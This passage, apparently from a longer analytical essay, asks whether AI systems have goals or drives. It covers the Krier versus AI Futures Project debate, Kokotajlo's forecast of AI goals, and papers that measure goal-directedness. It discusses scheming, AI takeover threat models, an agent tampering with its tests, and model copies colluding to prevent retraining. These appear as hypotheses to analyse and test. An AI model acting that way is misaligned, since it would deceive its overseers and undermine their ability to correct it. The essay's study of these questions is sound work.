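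He also uses the word "sphexish", after the digger wasp *Sphex*, which in a well-known story repeats the same inspection of its burrow every time an experimenter moves its prey. A sphexish system seems to pursue a goal but stops promoting it when circumstances change slightly. Carlsmith calls this "a spectrum rather than a binary" and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can reason their way through an unfamiliar task, often with decent results on the first attempt. They also reach into the cookie jar without deciding to. A bond trader's instincts may beat careful calculation in the bond market but fail her when she starts trading crypto.

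He expects AI systems of roughly human ability, and even somewhat more capable ones, to remain messy to some extent, because limited minds often do better with good habits than with explicit reasoning. He doesn't find this very reassuring, since humans are messy and still seek power.

Carlsmith also recognises that different claims require different degrees of goal-directedness. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to a fair range of situations in ways that reliably help it win, so it is plausibly goal-directed to some extent. To be a schemer, it would have to be far more goal-directed and play well because it had calculated that doing so would bring it power after training. Nobody thinks it does this. More advanced systems, such as personal assistants or AI scientists, may also be goal-directed to some extent but not enough to scheme. Carlsmith says that his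 report assumes a high standard of goal-directedness from the start in order to study scheming. He lists confusion about goal-directedness among his top candidates for how the whole discussion of AI alignment might be going wrong.

### Two bars on one scale

An invented scale illustrates the mistake of ignoring this gap. Suppose goal-directedness runs from 0, for a rock, to 1, for a utility maximiser. In this example, people correctly apply "wants" from 0.3 upwards, but a system resists correction strongly enough to threaten humanity only from 0.8 upwards. The most advanced AI system is at 0.5.

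"The system wants things" is then true, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. The argument continues that systems that want things will resist correction, so this one will. If "wants" requires only 0.3, that general claim is false, and this system is a counterexample. If "wants" requires 0.8, the general claim is true, but the system doesn't want anything. Both premises seem true only when the speaker uses 0.3 for one and 0.8 for the other. This is the shifting standard, or a motte and bailey if the speaker goes back to 0.3 whenever someone objects.

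This failure has nothing to do with the vagueness of "wants". If any cut-off from 0.2 to 0.4 is an admissible way to make the word precise, the system wants things on all of them and is still well below the danger bar at 0.8. The two bars also differ in that people could set the one for "wants" at 0.4 by agreeing to use the word that way, whereas the height of the danger bar depends on how machines and people would behave.

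The system may not stay safe, either. Grace's point about forces is that the outcome depends on how fast the system changes. If it gains 0.1 a year, it reaches 0.8 in three years, and if it gains 0.01 a year, it takes thirty. If it closes a tenth of its remaining distance to 0.7 each year, it never reaches 0.8, even though something keeps pushing it in the dangerous direction. Jenner and Treutlein in effect predict that progress won't level off below the bar. The employers and cautious buyers Grace describes are reasons it might.

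Nobody actually knows that the bar is at 0.8. If someone thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, they should conclude that a system at 0.5 is certainly below it, one at 0.7 has a 25% chance of being above it, and one at 0.9 has a 75% chance. So it makes sense to worry more as systems become more goal-directed, without knowing where the bar is or waiting for a system to cross it.

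There is also some reason to set the threshold for dangerous goal-directedness lower. If humans are near the middle of the spectrum, as Carlsmith suspects, then a species at about 0.5 has already driven many others to extinction, often because it wanted their land or meat and not because it had a single-minded plan. It could do this because it was far more capable than they were. The more capable an AI system is, the less persistence it may need to do the same to us, so an AI that is only as goal-directed as people may still be dangerous. A single scale also hides the difference between persistence at a task and willingness to go beyond it. For example, a system that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other is quite different from a system that scores 0.5 on both.

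Gowers's way of dividing the problem shows how the same mistake can enter a calculation. As Cheung sets it out, the probability of doom is a product of three factors:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K given W) × P(A given K and W)

W means that AI has wants, K that it wants us dead, and A that it is capable of killing us. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has a 20% chance of being strongly driven, that a strongly driven AI has a 50% chance of wanting to kill us, and that a milder one never would. If W means strong drive, P(W) is 0.2 and P(K given W) is 0.5, so their product is 0.1. If W has the weak sense, it also includes all the mild systems, so P(W) rises to about 1 and P(K given W) falls to 0.1. The product is still 0.1. Combining the 1 from the weak sense with the 0.5 from the strong sense gives 0.5, which is five times too high. Gowers can put P(W) at "basically 100%" as long as he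 estimates the next factor for wants of the same weak kind.

### "Computers Don't Want"

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, denies that AI is anywhere on such a scale. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), his review of the book for the blog Computational Complexity, he describes computing in terms of a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions, reads and writes memory, and produces output. In his view, the machine has no wants and only follows its instructions.

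He adds that simple instructions can produce behaviour too complicated to understand. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output will have a given nontrivial property. He thinks people mistake this complexity, and their own failure to understand it, for evidence of desires. He is right that it isn't evidence, since a program that prints baffling digits doesn't want anything under anyone's definition. But Soares and Yudkowsky infer wants from a system's reaching the same outcome despite many obstacles, a regularity that people can observe without reading any code.

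Several of Fortnow's readers asked what makes human brains different. A neuron also just responds to its inputs. If a thing that follows low-level rules can't want anything, and brains only compute, then people don't want anything either. Fortnow could hold that brains do more than compute, but he would have to say what. One reader suggested the approach of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can predict a thing from its physics, from its design or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. If we can learn little from a system's code, the last method may be the only practical one.

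Fortnow also says that goal-oriented behaviour in AI is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency. This contrast is doubtful, because a guard dog may also bite strangers as a result of its training, and strangers should still expect it to bite.

His complaint about the book's structure is better. He reads the third chapter as making a subtle argument that AI has no desires of its own but that we can reason about it as though it does. He says that in later chapters Yudkowsky and Soares "go all in" and treat superintelligence as really having preferences and acting in its own interest. Dropping "as though" is harmless in itself, because a system that reliably behaves as though it wants to stay switched on poses the same problem for the person trying to switch it off, whether or not it really wants to. The important change is in how much the system wants and for how long.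 A reader who agreed in the third chapter that AI steers towards outcomes has not yet agreed that it acts in its own interest. Yudkowsky and Soares need their further arguments, about unintended targets and human obstacles, to establish that.

### Is instrumental convergence incoherent?

An essayist writing as Arepo goes further than Grace or Fortnow and criticises the thesis on which the later steps depend. The essay, *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026), was published on the forum LessWrong in October. Arepo claims no expertise beyond two or three hundred hours of recent technical work in AI safety and some earlier thinking about preferences. The essay's opening summary contains several charges, not all of them about incoherence.

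One objection is that the thesis belongs to a class of sweeping predictions, made before there was any evidence, that have rarely come true. This is a reason for low confidence in the thesis, but not for calling it meaningless, since a prediction must mean something in order to fail. Another objection is that the definition has been "very murky" in use, perhaps too murky for any meaningful prediction about the real world. This objection combines vagueness with a lack of predictive content, which can occur separately. "Tall visitors will hit their heads on this beam" is vague, but it still predicts what will happen when a basketball team comes through the door. A precise statement may predict nothing because it is true by definition, which is the danger for Soares's claim about long tasks.

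Arepo then says that on the best interpretation of what the thesis predicted, it does much worse than a good high-level model of AI behaviour should. This is hard to reconcile with the title, because a thesis that can be interpreted but predicts badly is wrong or unhelpful, not incoherent.

Arepo's remaining charge is that the definition is probably "fundamentally unfixable". That would come close to a charge of incoherence if Arepo could show that every precise version of the thesis contradicts itself, as the rules for Unger's "nacknick" do. But philosophers have produced versions that don't seem to. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were drawn at random. The question has a definite answer for any given way of making the draw. Gallow does not champion the armchair case for doom, and Arepo's essay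 opens with his remark that the dangers of AI are not easy to identify from the armchair.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute one part of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that a rational agent will preserve its goals. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. If they are right, part of the thesis is false, so the thesis can't be empty of content.

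Arepo is still right that people use "instrumental convergence" loosely and rely on it heavily. The phrase can mean that some means are useful for most ends, which almost everyone accepts. It can mean that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would favour those means, which Gallow can test with mathematics. Or it can mean that the AI systems companies build will seize power, which is a prediction about machines. The fault is therefore partly ambiguity, which a writer can fix by saying which claim is meant. Evidence for the first claim gives little support to the third, because agents don't always pursue useful means. Most people never buy burglar's tools, for example, even though such tools would be useful for most people's ends.

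Critics of the pessimists also have trouble turning their view into a prediction. One critic offered Soares a bet of sorts, giving a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the critic was 85% confident that AI could do it while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4. Another reader objected that the critic had explained how to score the novels but not how to measure "tool-like", which was almost the whole disagreement.

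## Do AIs have drives? Séb Krier and the AI Futures Project, July 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, argued with one of its critics over whether AI systems have "drives". They too gave no way to measure the disputed term. In the group's long scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. But it does predict that humans will lose effective control of AI if companies keep racing to build superintelligence.

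Séb Krier, who leads policy development on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, replied with nine objections. Most of them concern economics, China and the power of governments. The seventh is about what sort of thing an advanced AI system would be.

### The exchange

Krier says the group holds a "Sand God" view of AI, which he thinks rests on questionable assumptions, including that AI systems have drives, that they are inherently misaligned, and that instrumental convergence makes a takeover inevitable. He doubts that great capabilities must arrive "packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". He expects people to ask whether he simply doesn't believe in superintelligence, and says that question misses the point. He prefers Drexler's account of AI and complains that the group hardly engages with such alternatives. He also objects to treating alignment, the match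 between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it, as a binary state that someone can "solve" once and for all.

The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. It took Krier to mean that nobody can speak of AIs as having drives or being aligned, and asked how else people were supposed to talk about AI behaviour. It said that staff at the leading AI companies routinely talk about their models' motivations because it is "useful and predictive" to take the intentional stance, Dennett's name for treating a thing as an agent. If by "unitary" Krier meant that there could be only one AI with one set of goals, the group said it was not predicting this, since its scenario contains many AIs with different goals. It also said it couldn't tell exactly how his view of AI goals differed from its own.

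Nobody clarified this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Krier had committed in advance not to engage further.

### "Drives"

Krier called it questionable to assume that AI systems have drives. The group's reply overstates this by treating it as a ban on the word.

If "drive" means only a tendency to bring something about despite obstacles, as in the behavioural definition of wanting, Krier has little reason to deny that some AI systems have drives. The usefulness of mental language is decent evidence for drives of this weak kind, but not for much more. Sailors say that a badly balanced boat "wants" to turn into the wind. This helps them predict how the boat will move, but they don't expect it to time its turn for when the helmsman isn't paying attention.

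Mental language is far more justified for AI systems than for boats. Someone who says that a coding agent wants its tests to pass can predict that it will try a second repair when the first one fails, and perhaps that it will tamper with the tests. But the group's forecast of lost control requires an agent to keep some aim of its own from one job to the next and pursue it against the people in charge. Talk of motivations may turn out to predict that too, but predicting the next repair doesn't show that it will. The group's reply adequately answers a ban on mental language, but its standard for using that language is too low to establish drives strong enough for its forecast.

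Krier is not entirely clear about the word either. In a September 2025 post about how people discuss AI, quoted in the blog post *we need new set of concepts ontology* (2025), he says that talk of future AIs "feels like a category error", and that people sometimes treat them as self-sovereign entities with their own goals, almost another species. A category error applies a word to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone says that Tuesday is heavy. But Krier also says that AIs of this sort are "not impossible", which nobody would say of a heavy Tuesday. He calls them only far from self-evident, and says he used to find the idea more convincing. So he seems to be claiming that such systems are unlikely, or at least unproven, and evidence can bear on that.

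### The 2025 forecast

The group had previously described in detail the goals it expected AIs to have. Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* (2025) discussed Agent-3, a fictional AI system from the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*. Agent-3 does the work of a human research engineer ten times faster, and its developer runs 200,000 copies of it. Kokotajlo uses "goals" to mean whatever aims and principles best describe Agent-3's behaviour.

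He sets out six hypotheses. Agent-3 might follow its written specification, the document in which its developers describe how it should behave. It might do what the developers intended, even where they wrote something else. It might adopt a distorted version of either. It might pursue reward, the high scores that training reinforces, or a proxy, something that accompanied reward during training. The last hypothesis covers everything else, including roles picked up from science fiction and conclusions reached by moral reasoning.

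Kokotajlo's example of a proxy comes from an experiment with a tiny neural network that learned to find cheese in simulated mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere near the top right. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. "Go to the corner, then get the cheese" had worked just as well during training as "get the cheese", so training had not corrected the difference.

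Useful means can also become ends, according to Kokotajlo. At first a system might work out on each task that more resources would help. This reasoning takes computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it and leaves a plain desire for resources. That would be a much stronger kind of drive than the boat's, since the system would keep gathering resources even when they no longer helped. Krier and the group could disagree about whether training has this effect even if they used every word in the same way, because it is a question of fact.

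Three members of the group estimated how likely each kind of goal was to "feature prominently" in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. The figures can add up to more than 100% because several kinds of goal may be prominent at once.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
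| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including useful means | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different contexts | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

These estimates have testable consequences, even though "prominently" is vague and the three call themselves extremely uncertain. Kokotajlo gives reward ten times the probability that Larsen does, and he describes a way to look for it. Developers can set up situations in which the system will earn a high score for doing something its specification plainly prohibits. A system that cares about reward should do the prohibited thing, and one that cares about the specification should refuse. If systems like Agent-3 nearly always refused, Kokotajlo would have to lower his estimate a lot, while Larsen would hardly have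 to change his.

In its reply to Krier, the group linked to this forecast as its reasoning about AI goals but said in the same sentence that it was now "mostly obsoleted", which withdrew most of the forecast's commitments. Forecasts about AI do go out of date, and a forecast must have some content to do so, but the group didn't say which parts had failed or what had replaced them.

This lends some support to Krier's complaint that the group's picture rests on older theory that few people have developed recently. The forecast fits the complaint less well, because in it Kokotajlo warns that the model of an agent maximising expected utility leads people to imagine long-term goals unrestrained by principles, and he bases several of his hypotheses on experiments with neural networks.

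### "Unitary"

Boudry noticed that the group had read "unitary" as "only one AI". As he understands Krier, the word means that an individual AI system has goals coherent enough for people to treat it as a single agent. If so, the group's answer doesn't address the objection, because a hundred AIs with different goals could each be unitary in this sense.

The group at least stated its reading conditionally, and Krier's own words make that reading understandable. In the 2025 post he contrasts the self-sovereign AI with "a distributed ecosystem of different models" from many companies and states, which sounds like a point about how many AIs there would be. His word "packaged" suggests a different meaning, that one system would hold all the capabilities instead of dividing them among specialised parts. "Unitary" is therefore ambiguous, and what the two sides disagree about depends on which meaning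 is intended.

Krier and the AI Futures Project both expect many AIs, but it isn't obvious how much comfort Krier can take from this. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies build twenty advanced systems and each has a 5% chance of developing dangerous drives. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one system develops them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Companies copy each other's methods, so the chances are probably not independent and the true figure would be lower, though not below 5%. On the other hand, a system with dangerous drives would have nineteen others to contend with, which makes it less likely to get its way.

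Counting AIs is also difficult. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 have the same parameters and share a memory, so someone could call them one AI or 200,000. That choice is about wording and doesn't settle the empirical question of whether the copies would act together.

If "unitary" means that one system holds all the capabilities, the disagreement is about engineering and business. Companies may find it cheaper to build one general model or to combine many narrow ones, and Krier and the group could both wait to see which they do.

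Coherence, which is Boudry's reading, comes in degrees, and on this point the group's forecast is closer to Krier's view than either side seems to have noticed. All three forecasters thought it at least 80% likely that Agent-3 would have different goals in different contexts. Kokotajlo compares this to a person who volunteers with activists, also has an office job, and adopts the aims of whichever group they are with. At work they never think about the politics of what their employer does, so they miss easy chances to help the activists. He adds that an agent's goals may be stable only within some normal range of circumstances, and that outside it the agent may behave unpredictably while remaining highly competent.

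An agent like this is not very unitary, but it isn't obviously safe. A company whose departments work against each other can still ruin a competitor. So the group's argument may require less coherence than Krier thinks it assumes, and the group could have made this point in reply.

Krier never says how coherent a system would have to be before he granted that it had drives of its own. Working independently for a long time would apparently not be enough, since he wrote in 2025 that agents running over long periods can still be tools. He wouldn't need to give a threshold if he were only calling an assumption unproven, but he also makes a forecast when he says it is "far more likely" that superintelligence will not look like what the group imagines. An exact cut-off isn't necessary, and it would be enough to describe one system that would clearly change his mind. Without such a description,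 he could call every new agent a more elaborate tool.

The word "must" is another problem. Krier denies that capabilities *must* come with unitary drives, but the group's argument requires only that they probably will if the race continues. Both could be right, because drives can be likely without being inevitable.

### "Aligned"

Krier cites a passage set in 2037 as evidence that the group treats alignment as binary. In it, somebody asks whether the AIs have been lying all along and is told that the safety cases show this to be impossible. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for some use. Outside that passage, the group generally treats alignment as a matter of degree. Kokotajlo's category for unintended versions of the goals covers systems that are "sorta aligned", or aligned in some ways and not in others, and the three forecasters gave it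 probabilities between 40% and 70%. The group also published a roadmap for a responsible AI company under Plan C, one of its alternatives to Plan A. A summary, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, uses the phrase "sufficiently aligned", which implies a threshold on a scale.

A decision can be binary even when the property it depends on is not. Driving ability comes in degrees, but an examiner has to pass or fail the candidate. The group's regulators likewise have to decide whether to permit a system, and they can do so without thinking that alignment is all or nothing. Krier is right that "impossible" is far too strong for what a safety case could show. But that objection is about certainty, and someone who thinks alignment comes in degrees could also be overconfident.

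Krier's more serious objection is to the phrase "once and for all." Passing a driving test at eighteen doesn't show that someone can drive at ninety, and an AI system may change with every round of training. In the scenario, humans hand over to the AIs in 2040, so a mistake at that point could be permanent. Krier prefers what he calls the usual trial and error, with exceptions for a few dangers such as biological weapons. The group replies that its plan allows ten more years of trial and error. Both sides want to learn from mistakes, but they disagree about whether people will still be able to correct an AI system after a serious one. This disagreement is factual, so redefining "aligned" would not resolve it.

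The word has another weakness, which neither side raised in the exchange. An AI can be aligned with an instruction on one reading and not on another. Kokotajlo gives the example of developers who write "Always be honest" in a specification. "Honest" is vague, because white lies and true but misleading statements are borderline cases. If training also rewards the system for finishing tasks and pleasing the people or programs that score it, a loose reading of "honest" will tend to earn more reward than a strict one. The system could then settle on the loosest precisification available, or drift past it, and still describe itself as following the rule. Vagueness can therefore do practical harm in an AI's instructions as well as in the debate about AI.

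### Three predictions

Some people think the argument about drives is really a simpler one about capability. Mowshowitz agrees with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that the two camps mainly differ over how soon superintelligence will come and how much it will change. A member of the AI Futures Project likewise commented under the group's reply that Krier doesn't believe in superintelligence as the group means it. Krier says his point is not about capabilities, so it makes sense to take him at his word and ask what each side should expect from equally capable systems.

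The following predictions are a reconstruction. Neither Krier nor the group has endorsed them, and the numbers in them are arbitrary.

1. **Aims that outlast a job.** Researchers give one model a hundred unrelated assignments, each a month long, and look for something that it pursues at the expense of the work although nobody asked for it, such as hoarding passwords or computing power. The group should expect the same unassigned aim to turn up in at least ten of the hundred. Krier should expect occasional oddities that differ from job to job.

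2. **Copies that act together.** Thousands of copies of a model work on separate tasks with a shared memory, and some of them learn that the developer plans to retrain the model. The group should expect copies on unrelated tasks to start helping each other prevent this once the model is capable enough. Krier should expect each copy to carry on with its own task, unless its instructions give it a reason to do otherwise.

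3. **Failures that grow.** In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview, Kokotajlo expects future AIs with longer-horizon goals to "fail far more ambitiously". The group should therefore predict that as companies move from day-long to year-long tasks, the worst failures will become harder to stop, and that repairs which worked on earlier systems will stop working. Krier should predict that failures stay within the task and that ordinary repairs keep up.

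These versions also contain vague words, such as "unrelated" and "capable enough", but the two sides could agree on cut-offs for them before looking at any results. That would be much harder for "unitary entity with drives of its own", because they would first have to agree on which of its meanings they were debating.

If all three predictions came out Krier's way, that would be strong evidence against the kind of drives he thinks the group assumes, but it wouldn't rule out every route to lost control. Mowshowitz describes one in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems because anyone who refuses falls behind competitors who don't. On his account, the AIs end up in charge without deceiving anyone or using force. This requires only that the systems be good at the work people give them.

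## Measuring goal-directedness: whether a number removes the vagueness

Krier and the AI Futures Project argued about drives without any way to measure them. An obvious remedy is to score how goal-directed an AI system is instead of asking whether it has goals. People do this with other vague words. A nurse can record a child's height as 131 centimetres without deciding where "tall for her age" begins.

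Height is an easy case because everyone agrees on what to measure. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal-directedness, and they don't all measure the same thing.

### Effort relative to ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The definition separates willingness from ability. A pupil who fails an exam may be lazy or may not understand the subject, and the teacher can't tell which from her mark alone. If she can solve the same problems one at a time, laziness becomes more likely.

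Their formula compares three levels of performance on a task:

GD = (A − R) / (C − R)

A is the model's actual average result, R is the average result of acting at random, and C is the average result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. A negative score means it did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers misjudged its abilities.

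C is the hard one to find because nobody can observe it directly. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and test the model on each part separately. They then simulate 10,000 attempts at the whole task by an imaginary agent that does each part as well as the model did in the separate tests.

The tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks. In the cognitive-effort task, it is given the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. A third task also requires the model to build those towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random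 one, and a passage from Wikipedia occasionally appears as a distraction. The last task combines the others, so the model has to measure the blocks before it plans and builds the towers.

In an invented example, four blocks are 10, 9, 7 and 6 centimetres tall. The six possible pairs make towers of 19, 17, 16, 16, 15 and 13 centimetres, so random choices average 16. When the model only has to measure the blocks, it takes many readings and makes small errors. If it built towers with errors that small, it would occasionally pick the wrong pair, and its towers would average 18.6 centimetres. But when it has to build the tower, it measures each block once, makes more mistakes and averages 17.3. Its score is (17.3 − 16) / (18.6 − 16), or 0.5.

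A second model also builds towers averaging 17.3 centimetres, but it estimates heights so badly that it can't build them any taller. It scores 1 because it makes full use of its abilities, which the first model does not.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness on the information-gathering and combined tasks, although the gap was too small to be certain. Several models reached full goal-directedness on the cognitive-effort task. All eight are old by late-2026 standards, so the results are now more useful for judging the method than current AI.

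The models fell short largely because they measured too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading of each of five blocks, wrote that it should probably take more, and went ahead anyway, with a poor result. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when its instructions told it to "really go for it" and worse when they said that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its abilities.

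Losing track in long conversations can't fully explain the models' results. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one by one within a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task. The ranking of the models also stayed roughly the same across the four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, it was similar in a separate test where a tower fell down partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up. The score therefore seems to measure something fairly stable about a model.

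But the score would also put a thermostat at the top of the scale. A working thermostat does everything it is able to do, so A equals C and its score is 1. A householder scores lower if she gets two quotes for insulation when she could easily have got five. This is not a flaw in Everitt and colleagues' experiment, because they designed the score for language models. But it shows that effort relative to ability is different from skill at getting round obstacles, which the householder has and the thermostat lacks. "Goal-directed" can mean either, so a score for one doesn't tell us whether a system is goal-directed in the other sense.

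### Predicting a mouse

An earlier formal measure does not adjust for ability. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance, which is justified when it helps people predict what a thing will do. The paper's score is how much better the predictions are when they assume a goal than when they are random guesses.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Somebody who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and the natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. Somebody who assumes the mouse is trying to reach the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes can give the move towards it a probability of 0.8 and the other move 0.2. The average logarithm of that prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference,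 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues call this maximum entropy goal-directedness. For each level of success, the predicted behaviour is the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so the only assumptions about the mouse are its goal and its degree of competence.

The scores mean little without details of the setting. A mouse that makes ten such choices can score up to 6.9, ten times the limit for one choice, without wanting cheese any more. In another experiment, a simulated agent took the best possible route to a target, but its score fell as the researchers made the target larger. This is sensible if the score measures evidence of aiming, since hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming than hitting a small one. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour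 is just as predictable.

The score depends even more on which outcomes the researchers consider. If the mouse wants water and they look only at cheese, it may score close to 0. But any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful. They treat a high score as evidence of goal-directedness, but warn that a system with a low score may still be goal-directed.

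### Looking inside the model

Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to a system's goals when the system has false beliefs. A man who drives to a shop without knowing it has closed comes home with nothing, even though he wanted to buy something. Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore tried to find out how a model represented its surroundings and whether its actions made sense given that representation (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026).

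The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. It received a text map of a square grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time, with the whole map always in view. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floor to mazes. The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. The figure was 100% on open floor and 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

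When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions didn't always override this association.

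They then trained probes, like those in the Othello experiment, to decode the contents of each square. The better type of probe was right about 70% of the time. It located the model and the goal to within two steps on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. The researchers treated the decoded maps as the model's beliefs and compared its moves with them.

Behaviour and decoded beliefs mostly agreed. On average, 82.5% of moves were the best available according to the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the 57.9% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some mistakes will be correct on a wrong map by chance. On fairly open floor, two of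 the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to any given square.

For every grid size, the moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, which suggests that the model contained information the probe did not recover. The researchers attribute this to their method, which limited the probe to a single goal square even when its prediction was uncertain. When they allowed several candidate squares, more of the moves fitted the decoded maps than the real grid. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because allowing more squares gives a move more ways to count as correct.

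The researchers then replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choice of moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the map itself or just before the answer. Replacing the activity in a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. So the probes found information about the goal, but the experiment did not show that the model used the information at those points to choose its moves.

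Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found a much clearer causal link in a different model. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct a list of operations to program, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position) that carried the next operation regardless of programming language. From these heads' output, they could get a correct description of the next operation about 90% of the time, three tokens (small pieces of text) before the model started to write it. When they copied this output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, the model wrote the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases.

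*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one. Even if an intervention succeeds, we still have to decide whether to call what it finds a "goal". The Qwen model rereads its instructions, compares them with the code it has written so far, and works out what remains to be done. It apparently doesn't keep its goal in one continuous internal state.

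Sen Sharma and colleagues say that whether this counts as having a goal depends on how the goal has to persist. If an agent must hold a single representation until the job is done, the model has no goal. If it only has to retrieve its aim when needed, as some theories of human memory suppose people do, the model has one. The second standard seems more reasonable, since a man who checks his shopping list in every aisle is trying to buy what is on it. But two people could agree on everything that happens in his head and still disagree about whether to call it a goal.

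The researchers tested whether the encoding lasts over time, which is easier than lasting through difficulty. They report that models of this size don't robustly persist when they meet obstacles. Their result is therefore good evidence that a model can have a goal in a modest sense, but it doesn't show the persistence against obstacles that worries pessimists.

### More than one dimension

A single score also assumes that agency varies along a single dimension. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* argues against this and describes agency using five dimensions. One is goal-directedness, in much the sense used so far. Autonomy is the ability to act without a prompt and, at higher levels, to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Intentionality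 is acting for reasons, which in its full form includes reflecting on them. Dung thinks that a system without any goal-directedness scores zero on the other four, but that otherwise a system can be high on one dimension and low on another.

On this account, one system has higher agency than another if it is at least equal on all five dimensions and ahead on at least one. If each is ahead on some dimension, neither has higher agency overall, so a speaker comparing them has to say which dimension they mean.

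Two invented systems illustrate this. The first runs a greenhouse for years without instructions. It opens vents, waters the beds and learns what each crop needs, but it never plans more than a few hours ahead. The second is a chatbot that draws up thirty-year plans for farms. It can defend its plans and revise them in response to good objections, but it does nothing until someone types a question, and it can't operate any equipment. Their scores out of ten might be as follows.

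| Dimension | Greenhouse controller | Farm planner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 8 | 2 |
| Efficacy | 7 | 1 |
| Planning | 2 | 9 |
| Intentionality | 1 | 4 |

The controller's scores add up to 23 and the planner's to 21, so the controller seems slightly more agentic. If planning counts double, the totals are 25 and 30, and the planner seems more agentic. Nothing about the two machines determines how much planning should count.

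Calling them equally agentic would also be wrong. If they were equal, any improvement to one would put it ahead. But if an engineer raises the planner's score for planning from 9 to 10, neither system is more agentic than the other, because the controller is still far better at acting on its own. Height is different, because when two people are not the same height, one of them is always taller.

This affects the argument from the continuum because a sorites series needs cases in order. Someone could turn the controller into the planner in a hundred small steps that lengthen its plans and reduce its independence. But that series would not lead from more agency to less, or from a clear case to a clear non-case, so it couldn't support the conclusion that neither system has goals.

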